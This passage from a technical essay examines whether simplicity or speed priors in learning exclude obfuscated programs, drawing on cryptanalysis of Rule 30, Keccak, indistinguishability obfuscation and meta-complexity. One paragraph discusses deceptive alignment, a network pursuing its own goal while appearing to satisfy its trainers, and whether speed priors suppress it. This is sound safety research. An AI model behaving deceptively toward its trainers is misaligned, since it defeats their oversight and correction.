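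The OR makes this possible, since a black cell blocks any influence from its right. Changes spread to the right by one cell per step but to the left by only about a quarter of a cell, so most of the guessed values don't reach the output in time to affect it. For rings of 17 cells, Meier and Staffelbach counted all the possible neighbouring columns and found about 42 on average, out of 131,072 sequences of that length. Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz measured the same asymmetry by flipping single cells in random starting rows and looking at one cell 20 steps later. The starting cells on its left together had about 3.3 times as much influence as those on its right, which are the ones the attack guesses.

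Meier and Staffelbach tested the attack on 100 random keys for each size of ring and averaged the number of trials over the easier half of the keys:

| Cells in the ring | Possible keys | Average trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 334 |
| 120 | $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ | 1,696 |
| 200 | $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ | 23,368 |
| 300 | $2.0 \times 10^{90}$ | 272,196 |

(The last row covers only the easiest 27% of keys.)

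Wolfram had suggested a ring of 127 cells for practical use. At that size, the attack needs fewer than 2,000 trials for half the keys. That is well under 100 million cell updates, which a modern laptop can do in about a second. Meier and Staffelbach estimated that a ring would need about 1,000 cells to be secure against the computers of 1991, so the figure would be higher today.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram accepts the attack but notes that there were signs from the start that a strong cipher should not use every cell in the column. The attack relies on that column, and skipping some cells would leave gaps in it. Wolfram also suggests that Rule 30's simplicity might justify trusting it almost as much as the difficulty of factoring, though far fewer people have tried to break it.

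This seems too generous, because factoring has withstood much more effort, while the first published version of the Rule 30 cipher was broken after about six years. Wolfram points out that finding a starting row is NP-complete for cellular automata in general, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. But nobody has proved this for Rule 30, and a proof would show only that some cases are hard, while a cipher needs nearly all of them to be. A version with a long ring and sparse sampling may well be secure, but there is not much reason to believe so beyond the lack of a published attack.

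### One-way functions in a single step

Some other cellular automata have stronger evidence of hardness. In *Cryptography by Cellular Automata or How Fast Can Complexity Emerge in Nature?*, Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz (2010) construct one that computes a one-way function in a single step, under a standard assumption about error-correcting codes. They note that neither Wolfram's generator nor its successors have a comparable proof of security.

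If random linear codes are hard to decode, no efficient algorithm can find a secret list of bits $x$ from a random matrix $M$ and $Mx + e$ modulo 2, where most entries of the error vector $e$ are zero. This assumption closely resembles the LPN assumption behind iO.

Unlike Rule 30, the automaton runs on a two-dimensional grid, like Conway's Game of Life, and its rule can vary from cell to cell, though not over time. Its cells are still 0 or 1. The construction uses randomised encodings like those in the previous section, with the added requirement that each output depend only on bits close to it on the grid.

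Both the single step and the second dimension matter here. In one dimension, a single step is always easy to invert, even if every cell has its own rule. An algorithm can move along the row, tracking which values of the last few cells are still possible, and that list stays short.

In two dimensions the list can get very long, because an algorithm that sweeps across a square grid of $n$ cells must track a line of $\sqrt{n}$ cells. The attack still takes time $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$, far less than the $2^n$ needed to try every starting grid. If the constant in the exponent were 1, a grid would need at least $128^2 = 16{,}384$ cells for this attack to take $2^{128}$ steps. Applebaum and colleagues prove that their constructions are about as secure as the attack allows.

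The grid also means that an efficient algorithm can always find a starting grid that leads to the right result in all but a small constant fraction of cells. A single step can give a pseudorandom generator if some of the starting cells count as part of the output, but not one that makes the seed longer by a constant factor. A local generator with free wiring can do that under the usual assumptions. The grid forces neighbouring outputs to share inputs, so it can't provide the strong expansion that Goldreich's function relies on, though a one-way function apparently doesn't need that expansion.

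### The nonlinear step in SHA-3

Keccak, the algorithm behind the hash standard SHA-3, contains a rule that is about as simple as Rule 30. Keccak repeatedly scrambles a block of 1,600 bits, arranged in rows of five. In a step called chi, each bit $a$ becomes

$$a' = a \oplus (\lnot b \land c),$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the next two bits in its row, $\lnot$ is NOT and $\land$ is AND. The row wraps round, so 10110 becomes 00100, for example. Pastor's program for Keccak has a comment that describes chi in the same way, as XORing each bit with a nonlinear function of two others.

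Up to a shift of one cell, this is Rule 210. Flipping every output bit turns it into Rule 45, which, along with Rule 30, was one of the two best rules Wolfram found for generating random sequences. Meier and Staffelbach attacked both and found Rule 45 weaker. For a ring of 400 cells, half the keys could be found in about 14,400 trials on average. So the rule at the centre of a widely trusted hash function makes a poor cipher when used the way Wolfram used Rule 30.

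Keccak combines it with other steps. In the code published by Osmocom, an open-source telephony project, each of 24 rounds applies three steps called theta, rho and pi before chi. Theta XORs each bit with ten others, taken from two columns of five. Rho and pi then move the bits to new positions. (A last step, iota, flips a few bits so that the rounds differ.)

Chi is the only nonlinear step. Without it, every output bit would be a sum of input bits, possibly flipped, however many rounds there were, and linear algebra would undo the whole thing. Rule 30 depends on nonlinearity in the same way. Its formula can also be written as

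$$x_i' = x_{i-1} + x_i + x_{i+1} + x_i x_{i+1} \pmod 2,$$

and without the product it becomes Rule 150, which produces a regular, nested pattern with a simple formula for its cells.

But chi alone would be useless, because the 320 rows would never interact and each has only 32 possible values, so an attacker could invert it with a small lookup table. The mixing steps connect the rows. Chi computes each bit from three bits, and through the mixing steps each of those depends on up to eleven bits of the previous round, so one round makes each bit depend on at most 33. After a few rounds, every bit depends on the whole block.

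Repetition also makes the equations more complicated. One round gives equations with products of two bits, and each further round can double the number of bits in a product, so a product can contain 1,024 bits after ten rounds. The attack from the previous section that treats each product as a separate unknown soon has too many unknowns to solve for.

Despite this scrambling, Keccak's 24 rounds are not one-way. Each round is reversible, so anyone who has all 1,600 bits can run it backwards, as with a full row of Rule 30. SHA-3 is hard to invert because it reveals only part of the block. The 256-bit version keeps the other 1,344 bits secret. In Rule 30, an attacker can guess the unseen cells because few of them affect the output, so a wrong guess often doesn't matter. Keccak's mixing is meant to prevent this, since it spreads almost any error in the unseen bits through the whole block within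 a few rounds.

Nobody has derived the security of SHA-3 from the hardness of a problem like decoding random codes. Confidence in it comes mainly from failed public attempts to break it, including during the contest in which the US standards agency NIST chose Keccak as SHA-3 from 64 entries. That is much better evidence than Rule 30 has, and Keccak's program still fits on about a page.

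## Charging for running time and program size

A short program can require a great deal of computation, but $K$ counts only its length. A defender of the simplicity argument could therefore object that $K$ is the wrong measure. An obfuscated program may have a short description, but it takes up a lot of space and runs slowly, so a learner with limited resources might reject it.

### Measures that count time

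Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, define the two standard measures of this kind. Time-bounded complexity sets a deadline:

$$K^t(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| : p \text{ prints } x \text{ within } t(|x|) \text{ steps} \,\}.$$

One chooses the function $t$ in advance, for example the square or cube of the length of $x$. Levin complexity has no deadline and charges for time instead:

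$$Kt(x) = \min_{p,\,\tau} \{\, |p| + \log_2 \tau : p \text{ prints } x \text{ in } \tau \text{ steps} \,\}.$$

$Kt$ adds one bit for each doubling of a program's running time. This weighting comes from blind search for a program that prints $x$. The search starts with a limit $k$, runs every program $p$ of at most $k$ bits for $2^{k-|p|}$ steps, and raises $k$ by one if none of them prints $x$. There are $2^\ell$ programs of length $\ell$ and each gets $2^{k-\ell}$ steps, so each length takes $2^k$ steps in total. The search succeeds when $k$ reaches $Kt(x)$, so adding one bit to the program makes it as much harder to find as doubling its running time does.

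Lu and Oliveira give prime numbers as an example. The fastest known method that provably produces an $n$-bit prime without random bits takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, so some $n$-bit prime has a $Kt$ of little more than $n/2$. If for every $n$ some $n$-bit prime had a much lower $Kt$, blind search would find one faster.

A speed prior turns this kind of charge into a probability distribution. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original one in 2002. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that gives a string $x$ the weight

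$$S(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{\tau(p)},$$

where $\tau(p)$ is the time that $p$ takes to print $x$. The largest term in the sum is about $2^{-Kt(x)}$. They prove that a predictor based on this prior makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. Computing the prior itself takes far longer than polynomial time, so nobody could use the predictor directly.

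### Printing a program and running it

Two running times could matter for an obfuscated program with text $x$: the time the obfuscator takes to print $x$ and the time $x$ takes to run on an input. The measures $K^t(x)$ and $Kt(x)$ account only for the printing time.

Printing the text takes relatively few steps, because an obfuscator is efficient by definition. Suppose Alice's seeded obfuscator needs $10^{18}$ steps, or about 30 years at a billion steps per second. That running time adds 60 bits to a description of at least 100,000 bits. Under $K^t$, the description remains valid if the obfuscator finishes before the deadline. For a text of $10^{11}$ bits, a quadratic deadline allows $10^{22}$ steps, which is more than enough.

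Charging for printing time does close one loophole, though. Under $K$, obfuscated versions are less likely than the plain program because of the length of the obfuscator's code. A description might avoid most of that length by searching through all proofs for a secure obfuscator. If the first suitable proof has $L$ bits, the search takes about $2^L$ steps, which adds $L$ bits under $Kt$. The proof has to specify the obfuscator, so the search saves nothing over writing out the code. With a polynomial deadline, the search would normally not finish at all.

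The penalty on a program can also include the logarithm of its running time on the inputs. If the obfuscated version is a billion times slower than the plain one, its penalty rises by $\log_2 10^9$, or about 30 bits, relative to the plain one's. More data don't increase this difference, since a trillion examples multiply both running times by a trillion. A learner that weights programs by $2^{-K}$ already gives the obfuscated versions less than $2^{-100{,}000}$ times the weight of the plain program, so another factor of a billion hardly matters. It also hardly matters when the preference for short programs is so weak that the obfuscated versions outweigh the plain one by millions of bits.

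The size of the penalty on running time matters in another debate about speed priors, over whether they prevent deceptive alignment, in which a network has a goal of its own but works out what its trainers want and does that during training. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, an Alignment Forum post, describes this debate. Working out what the trainers want takes extra computation, so a sharp speed prior might "squeeze out" the deception. The post's rebuttal is that fast learners on varied tasks tend to find the simplest solutions anyway, which brings back the risks of a simplicity prior. A logarithmic penalty would also be a very weak deterrent, since a network that doubled its computation in order to deceive would add only one bit to its penalty.

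### Fixed limits

A fixed limit on size is much stricter. A network performs roughly the same number of operations on every input, and its depth limits how many can run in sequence. If the plain version of a program uses more than a billionth of the available operations, a version that needs a billion times as many doesn't fit.

Such limits rule out using today's general-purpose obfuscators for almost anything useful. The plain AND of 32 bits takes 31 gates, but a version obfuscated in 2017 took about $10^{11}$ bits. Even if the size grew only in proportion to the number of gates, a network with $10^{13}$ bits of weights would have room for about 3,000 obfuscated gates and nothing else.

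Newer constructions grow more slowly in theory but are still impractical. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues designed circuits for a signature scheme in which signing a message destroys the key (*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, 2026). The scheme needs iO to be secure, but they implemented it without obfuscation. The best known overhead is nearly proportional to the size of the original circuit, and they found even that too large.

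However, this depends on current engineering. The definition of iO allows the obfuscated program to be polynomially larger than the original, so a rule that allows circuits of any polynomial size doesn't exclude it. Only a specific size limit would, and a better obfuscator might produce programs that fit under that limit.

Ciphers and hash functions already fit. One can count the gates in Keccak from the description of its steps. In each round, theta uses 1,280 XORs to add up the 320 columns, 320 to combine the sums in pairs, and 1,600 to add the results to the block. Chi uses 1,600 gates each of NOT, AND and XOR. Rho and pi only move bits around, which takes no gates. That makes 8,000 gates per round and 192,000 for all 24 rounds, apart from the few flips in iota. The same kind of count gives four gates for each output of Goldreich's five-input function, and cryptographers have published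 compact circuits for AES:

| Function | AND gates | All gates |
|---|---|---|
| Goldreich's generator, 1,024 to 2,048 bits | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| AES-128, one block | 6,400 | under 40,000 |
| Keccak, one block | 38,400 | 192,000 |

(These counts treat XOR as a single gate. Building it from AND, OR and NOT takes four.)

A ReLU unit can compute the AND of two bits as $\max(0, a+b-1)$, and their XOR is $a+b$ minus twice their AND. Each gate therefore needs only a few weights, and a network that computes all of Keccak might need one or two million nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

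A limit on depth is harder for Keccak to meet. Each round is about eight gates deep, so the whole computation has a depth of about 190, although neural units with many inputs can combine some of these steps. Goldreich's generator has a depth of three, so any depth limit that allows ordinary computation would also allow it.

### Obfuscation with little overhead

The bulk of obfuscated programs is also not inherent in every setting. Ananth, Jain and Sahai (2017) showed how to obfuscate a program $M$ so that the result has size

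$$2|M| + \mathrm{poly}(\lambda, L),$$

where $L$ is the maximum length of the input and $\lambda$ is the security parameter, a number that one raises to make attacks harder. Earlier methods multiplied the size of $M$ by at least $\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 128$ the program would have become at least 128 times longer.

The obfuscated program consists of an encrypted form of $M$ and an input encoder. The encrypted form is about twice as long as $M$ and requires only standard encryption tools to make. The input encoder is a small program that contains the secret key and converts each input $x$ into a matching encrypted form. Anyone can combine the two encrypted forms to get $M(x)$. Only the input encoder needs iO, and its size doesn't depend on $M$. A single obfuscated circuit can even encode inputs for many programs at once.

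The second term in the formula covers the obfuscated encoder, so it is still enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that it came to $10^{15}$ bits. A program of a million bits would then grow by a factor of a billion, but one of $10^{16}$ bits would only slightly more than double. Because this term is fixed, it matters less the longer the program is.

Jain, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, give a helpful way to see where a factor of two can come from. Suppose an obfuscator can hide any change of a few bits that doesn't affect what the program computes. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be equivalent programs of the same length. One can get from one to the other in small steps:

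1. Add blank space to $M_1$, and copy $M_2$ into it bit by bit.
2. Change the starting state, so that the computer runs $M_2$ instead of $M_1$.
3. Erase $M_1$ bit by bit.

The function stays the same at every step, so no efficient test can detect any step or tell the obfuscated versions of $M_1$ and $M_2$ apart. But the program must have room for both $M_1$ and $M_2$ during the middle steps, which doubles its length. Similar programs need less extra room. A program that always outputs 0 needs almost none, because the program it is compared with is trivial. Alice's $P_y$ is almost surely such a program, so obfuscating it would add only a fixed amount to its length. This fixed bound requires a stronger form of iO, for which only candidate constructions exist.

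All of these sizes measure the length of the program's text. For circuits, Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, prove that some overhead is unavoidable. Let $s$ be the number of gates in a circuit with many output bits. Unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, no efficient iO can always keep the result within

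$$s + \frac{s}{b \log s} + \mathrm{poly}(\lambda)$$

gates, where $b$ is a constant. For a circuit of a million gates, the middle term is about $50{,}000/b$.

The proof uses an obfuscator with less overhead to attack a hash function $H$. Suppose Alice has a random input $x$ and wants a different input with the same hash. Because finding the smallest circuit for a function with many outputs is NP-hard, she can translate the problem of finding an input with hash $H(x)$ into one of finding a small circuit. She already knows one solution, $x$, which gives her one small circuit to obfuscate. If obfuscation adds very few gates, the result is still small enough to translate back into an input with hash $H(x)$. The obfuscator hides which small circuit she used, so the new input can't depend much on which solution she started with. Since there are many solutions, the new input will usually differ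 from $x$.

Such an obfuscator would therefore break every hash function of this kind. But these hash functions exist if one-way functions do, and Komargodski, Moran and colleagues had already proved in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* (2014) that efficient iO implies that one-way functions exist, unless the hard problems are in fact easy.

A learner with a strong enough preference for few gates would thus reject some of the output of any efficient general-purpose obfuscator. A learner with a weaker preference might still accept that output, since an overhead of a few per cent could satisfy the bound.

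### The smallest circuit

At the extreme, a learner would always choose the smallest circuit for its function, and the alphabetically first one if there were several. This rule perfectly satisfies the security condition of iO, because equivalent circuits lead to the same smallest circuit. It does so even though a smallest circuit has no unnecessary gates, which might seem ideal for interpretability.

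The rule is normally far too slow to count as an efficient obfuscator, but it becomes efficient if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Checking whether two circuits are equivalent would then be easy, because any input on which they differ is easy to check. This would make a smaller equivalent circuit easy to check, and therefore easy to find, so iO would exist, as Komargodski and colleagues note.

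*On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) proves that iO hides as much as any other obfuscation, but only for efficient obfuscators. The proof requires someone to run the iO obfuscator on another obfuscated version of the program, which isn't feasible if the obfuscator takes too long. The result therefore doesn't establish that smallest circuits are as unreadable as circuits can be if finding them takes that long.

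Bob's program $P_y$ is a good example of the difference. With Goldreich's generator, it needs 8,192 gates to compute $G$ and 2,048 to compare the result with $y$, or 10,240 in all. The smallest circuit for the same function has only 1,024:

- AND together the input bits that are 1 in $s$.
- OR together the input bits that are 0 in $s$, and negate the result.
- AND the two results.

No circuit can do better (unless $s$ is all 1s, when 1,023 gates are enough). The output depends on 1,024 input bits, and combining them takes at least 1,023 two-input gates. A circuit with exactly 1,023 gates would use each input bit only once and contain no NOT gates. It couldn't contain an XOR, because flipping both of an XOR's inputs leaves its output unchanged, so the circuit would accept an input other than $s$. With only ANDs and ORs, changing an input bit from 0 to 1 could never change the output from 1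 to 0, as it must when $s$ contains a 0.

Anyone can read $s$ off this smallest circuit, but $P_y$, which is ten times larger, hides $s$ if $G$ is secure.

An efficient iO obfuscator, by contrast, could start from the 1,024-gate circuit and hide $s$. The circuit would first need padding to 10,240 gates, the size of $P_y$. Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2014), in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, include this size condition when they describe iO as the best possible obfuscation. A size limit therefore also weakens the guarantee, which covers only alternatives that fit within the limit.

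An efficient best-possible obfuscator may hide very little. Goldwasser and Rothblum consider ordered binary decision diagrams, flowcharts that check input bits in a fixed order, each at most once. For a given order, each function has a unique smallest diagram, and a fast algorithm can find it from any other diagram for that function. Minimising is therefore an efficient and perfect form of iO for these diagrams. But the smallest diagram for a function that accepts a single 128-bit input is a chain of 128 checks. At each check, the correct bit leads to the next one and the wrong bit leads to 0, so a reader can find the accepted input by following the chain. This is the best possible obfuscation only because the input can also be found from every other diagram for the function.

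Obfuscators between these extremes also show how much efficiency matters. *On the Complexity of Compressing Obfuscation* (Asharov, Komargodski and colleagues, 2022) studies obfuscators that may take as long to run as writing out the function's full table of outputs, provided that the result is slightly shorter than the table. Ordinary iO combined with one-way functions gives public-key encryption, but Asharov and colleagues prove that these slower obfuscators can't replace iO in that combination, at least in constructions that use the obfuscator as a black box.

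Minimising a circuit also differs from efficient obfuscation in what happens to the original program. The smallest circuit depends only on the function, so it contains no trace of the circuit that somebody started with. An efficient obfuscator almost certainly has to leave such traces, according to a short proof by Volkovich (2021), in *The Final Nail in the Coffin of Statistically-Secure Obfuscator*. Suppose an efficient obfuscator $O$ always preserved the function and left no traces that even unlimited computation could detect. Let $C$ be a circuit that outputs 0 on every input, and let $Z$ be an obviously constant circuit of the same size. Then some random strings $r$ and $r'$ would give

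$$O(C;r) = O(Z;r').$$

Anyone could check this equation quickly. It would prove that $C$ never outputs 1, because if it did, the two obfuscated circuits would compute different functions and could not be identical. Every circuit that always outputs 0 would then have a short proof of that fact, so NP would equal coNP, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

Preferring the smallest circuit would therefore remove whatever an obfuscator had added, including the hidden traces of the original, but it would not guarantee a readable result. The smallest circuit for a secure generator $G$ is as hard to invert as any other circuit for $G$, because the hardness is a property of the function. Even a function that is easy to understand may have a smallest circuit that is hard to follow.

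Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices is a familiar case. The textbook method uses eight multiplications, and each product is visibly a part of one entry of the answer. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method with seven, and mathematicians later proved that six are not enough. One of Strassen's seven products is

$$(a_{11} + a_{22})(b_{11} + b_{22}).$$

Strassen's method produces the term $a_{11}b_{22}$, which isn't part of any entry of the answer and cancels only when one combines the products. The method uses more additions than the textbook version, but it is the smallest possible if one counts only multiplications. A reader who didn't already know what it computed would find it much harder to work out than the textbook version.

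## Simplicity that an efficient algorithm can detect

Under Kolmogorov complexity, $K^t$ and circuit size, an object is simple if it has a short description, even if nobody could ever find that description. But training has to finish in a feasible time, so the simplicity that matters may be the kind an efficient algorithm can detect. Meta-complexity is the study of how hard it is to recognise or find short descriptions.

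### Compressing obfuscated code

Alice's seeded program has a short description: the code of the obfuscator $O$ and the generator $G$, the plain program $P$, and a 128-bit seed. If an efficient compressor could recover this description from the obfuscated text, anyone could take two equivalent programs of equal size, have a friend secretly obfuscate one of them, and run the compressor on the result. The description would contain the program the friend had used, which is what indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides.

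The compressor fails even if it is given $P$ and only has to find the seed. If Alice had flipped coins instead of using $G$, almost certainly no 128-bit seed would reproduce her text (assuming that different coin flips give different texts). A compressor that found seeds would therefore distinguish $G$'s output from coin flips.

The same goes for any other way of exploiting the seed. Running an efficient compressor and measuring the length of its output is an efficient test, so the compressor must shorten seeded code by about as much as it shortens code made with coin flips. By the counting argument, it usually can't compress the coin-flip version much below $|r|$ bits, where $|r|$ is the number of flips. It therefore usually can't compress the seeded version much below $|r|$ bits either, although a far shorter description exists.

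Obfuscated code can still be compressible in other ways that reveal nothing about $P$. If the program stores its encrypted values as decimal digits, with eight bits per digit, a compressor can cut the file by more than half, because a random digit carries only about 3.3 bits of information. It can also remove padding and repeated headers.

### What ordinary compressors measure

Lempel-Ziv complexity, which Valle Pérez and colleagues used as a stand-in for $K$, is quick to compute, so it also works as a test of randomness. Coin flips almost always score close to the maximum. If the output of a secure generator scored noticeably lower, the score would distinguish it from coin flips and break the generator.

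A million bits that AES generates from a random 128-bit key have a $K^t$ of at most about 10,000 bits, nearly all of it for the AES code. But a Lempel-Ziv compressor leaves them about a million bits long, and so does any other efficient compressor without the key. A short compressed length is therefore good evidence of simplicity, but a long one may only mean that the pattern is cryptographic.

The preference for functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity seen in experiments on simplicity bias is also a preference against functions whose output tables look random, such as pseudorandom functions (PRFs). This is some reassurance that networks won't learn ciphers by accident, though the 128-bit tables in the experiments are too short for us to infer much about them from the theory. The preference doesn't help against gratuitous obfuscation, which leaves the output table unchanged.

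### Computing $K^t$ and breaking cryptography

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that cryptography limits how closely an efficient proxy can match $K^t$. For any polynomial $t$ with $t(n) \ge (1+\varepsilon)n$ for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard on average, meaning that there is a polynomial $p$ such that every efficient randomised algorithm gets $K^t(x)$ wrong for at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of the $n$-bit strings $x$, for all large enough $n$.

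The proof that the hardness of $K^t$ gives a one-way function starts with a function that runs programs. This function takes a number $\ell$ and a string of bits, runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for $t(n)$ steps, and outputs $\ell$ and whatever the program prints. Someone who could invert it could find the shortest fast program for a string $z$ by trying to invert $(1, z)$, then $(2, z)$, and so on until one attempt succeeded. So if $K^t$ is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert on a noticeable fraction of inputs, and a standard construction turns it into a proper one-way function.

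The other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator. An algorithm that computed $K^t$ correctly on every string would break the generator, because the generator's outputs have low $K^t$ and nearly all random strings have high $K^t$. But an algorithm that is right about most strings could be wrong about every output, since outputs are rare. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit outputs, at most one string in $2^{128}$ is an output. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses very little of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that a mostly correct algorithm must be correct on many of them.

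The hardness is "mild" because a trivial guess is nearly always close, and the only difficulty is spotting the rare strings that are simple. For a random string of 1,024 bits, the guess "1,024" is within about 20 bits of $K^t$ for all but about one string in a million. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do much better than this kind of guess.

Anyone who has a short, fast program for a string can still easily certify that the string is simple by publishing the program for others to run. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient procedure can reliably decide whether an arbitrary string has such a program, so nobody can add an exact, general-purpose $K^t$ penalty to a training method.

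The theorem concerns uniformly random strings, and a trained network's weights are far from uniformly random, so an efficient estimate could be quite accurate for ordinary networks. The direct argument above is the stronger reason to doubt such estimates for obfuscated code, since it applies to nearly every seed Alice might choose.

For some related measures, hardness has been proved without unproven assumptions. Lu and Oliveira describe proofs that no efficient randomised algorithm can solve certain problems of estimating a string's complexity when the program that prints the string may use randomness.

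A short description that nobody can find also differs from one that doesn't exist. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (Ball and Guan, 2026) studies a protocol in which a computer proves that it is using a lot of storage. The protocol requires a string that expands from a short description in some time $T$, but for which no description noticeably shorter than the string expands within a smaller time $t$. Otherwise a cheat could store such a description and expand it on demand.

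A generator that fools even tests that can guess can produce strings with no short, fast description. If an output had such a description, a test could guess it, check it, and so recognise the output as the generator's. This construction assumes that some exponential-time problems need exponentially large circuits, even when the circuits may guess. Alice's program, by contrast, has low $K^t$ for a suitable $t$, and the only obstacle is finding the description.

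### From compression to learning

A survey from October 2026 sets out how far learning and compression amount to the same thing. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, begin with a classical theorem that supports half of Bushnaq's argument. Suppose a learner outputs a hypothesis of at most $\ell$ bits that fits all $m$ examples, and

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ell \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

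Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the hypothesis errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples from the same source. This is because a hypothesis with a higher error rate fits $m$ independent examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, and there are only about $2^\ell$ hypotheses, so the probability that any such hypothesis fits them all is at most about $2^\ell e^{-\varepsilon m}$.

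For a hypothesis of a million bits, an error rate of 1% and 99% confidence, this requires about 69 million examples. The theorem's guarantee doesn't depend on what the bits mean, so a hypothesis in the form "obfuscator, plain program, seed" gets the same guarantee as a readable one of equal length. Good performance on new data is therefore evidence that a hypothesis has a short description, but not that the description is clear.

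The theorem also assumes that the short hypothesis is given, and finding it may be hard. Goldberg and colleagues show that the gap in difficulty between recognising that data have a short description and producing one is often smaller than it looks. Many of the results they survey turn a procedure that only separates structured data from random data into a full learning algorithm. An efficient detector of simplicity for unrestricted circuits would therefore let people learn functions that, under standard cryptographic conjectures, no efficient algorithm can learn.

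### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Most of the measures so far give a single number, so a string that looks like noise has to count as either simple or complex. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, split the number in two. They consider a random variable $X$ (for example, a whole dataset) and an observer with a time limit $T$. A model is a program that can, within the limit, both draw samples from a probability distribution and compute the probability of any given string. The best model minimises the total description length,

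$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\,\big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}.$$

The length of this model, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The other term, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

For $n$ coin flips the best model is "all strings are equally likely", so the epiplexity is a small constant and the entropy is about $n$. Finzi and colleagues prove that a pseudorandom generator's output gets nearly the same scores from an observer with polynomial time:

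$$H > n - 2 - n\varepsilon, \qquad S \le c + n\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage of any efficient test and $c$ is a constant. A model that predicted the output better would amount to a test that broke the generator. The million bits from AES therefore get very different scores:

| Measure | Approximate score in bits |
|---|---|
| $K$ and $K^t$ | at most 10,000 |
| Lempel-Ziv compression | 1,000,000 |
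| Time-bounded entropy | 1,000,000 |
| Epiplexity | a small constant |

The requirement that a model compute probabilities also deals with Alice's trick. The instruction "run $O$ on $P$ with fresh random bits" is short and produces samples quickly, but to count as a model it would also have to compute the probability of any given text, and so recognise the texts that $O$ could have made from $P$. Normally this would distinguish obfuscated versions of $P$ from obfuscated versions of an equivalent program, and iO rules that out. The random-looking parts of obfuscated code therefore count as entropy.

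It is harder to show that anything has high epiplexity. The paper's only general lower bound assumes that one-way functions exist and grows like $\log n$, which is about 20 bits for a million-bit string, up to a constant factor. The evidence for larger values comes from training networks. A rough estimate of a network's description length is the area between its loss curve and its final loss, which measures in bits how much its predictions improved. A more rigorous method encodes a student network trained on samples from a teacher network, and usually gives values several times smaller.

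One experiment used three cellular automata, each with an eight-bit rule. Language models received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps shift the row. The models learned this quickly, and measured entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under Rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, the models kept improving and epiplexity was high. Under Rule 30 they made no progress, so measured entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was near zero.

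A short program can simulate 48 steps of Rule 30 on 64 cells perfectly with 3,072 cell updates, so the Rule 30 result can't mean that prediction needs too much computation. The experiment measured how well these networks learned to predict by gradient descent, which gives only an upper bound on the entropy.

Another experiment has a similar problem. Finzi and colleagues treat eight steps of Rule 30 on a ring as a conjectured one-way function, and report that a network predicts the forward direction perfectly but never does as well in reverse. Yet anyone who has the whole row can use the sideways formula to undo each step with four guesses. Networks can evidently fail to find a short, fast program even when one exists. Epiplexity as people measure it therefore reflects the training method as much as it reflects computation.

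Other results complicate the simplicity argument more directly. In one experiment, a network saw only some of the input bits to four steps of Rule 30 and had to work out the hidden bits from the output as it appeared. The computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits $h$, as if the network were trying all $2^h$ possibilities, and the epiplexity rose. On Rule 54, a network that predicted the final row without computing the intermediate steps learned more about the moving patterns as its computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, a network that could apply the rule step by step did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly.

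So a learner with limited computation can end up with a much longer program than the one that generated its data. Someone interpreting that longer program won't find an eight-bit rule in it, even though the program isn't obfuscated.

Among natural data, text had the highest epiplexity and small photographs the lowest, with over 99% of the information in the photographs counting as random. Chess games written with the final position first and then the moves had higher epiplexity than the same games in the usual order, and a network trained on them was better at judging who was ahead.

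A learner that minimised this two-part description would never learn a PRF from examples, because it would treat the outputs as noise. Like a learner that minimises $K$, it would also choose a plain program over its obfuscated versions. Nobody can currently train for this directly. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), gradient descent would need a signal on each batch that takes little compute, and neither estimation method provides one.

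### Learning a function by running it

Someone who can't read an obfuscated program can still run it on inputs of their choice. Suppose they have the 12 GB program from 2017 and know that it computes the AND of some of its 32 inputs, but not which ones. They run it on all 1s, which gives 1, and then once for each input, with only that input set to 0. An input belongs to the AND exactly when setting it to 0 changes the output. After these 33 runs, they can write the function on one line.

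An efficient algorithm can detect this kind of simplicity through exact learning from queries. It asks for a function's outputs, then returns a program that agrees with the original on every input. That program depends only on the answers, so the algorithm returns the same one for every obfuscated copy of the function. Obfuscation therefore can't hide anything that is visible in that program.

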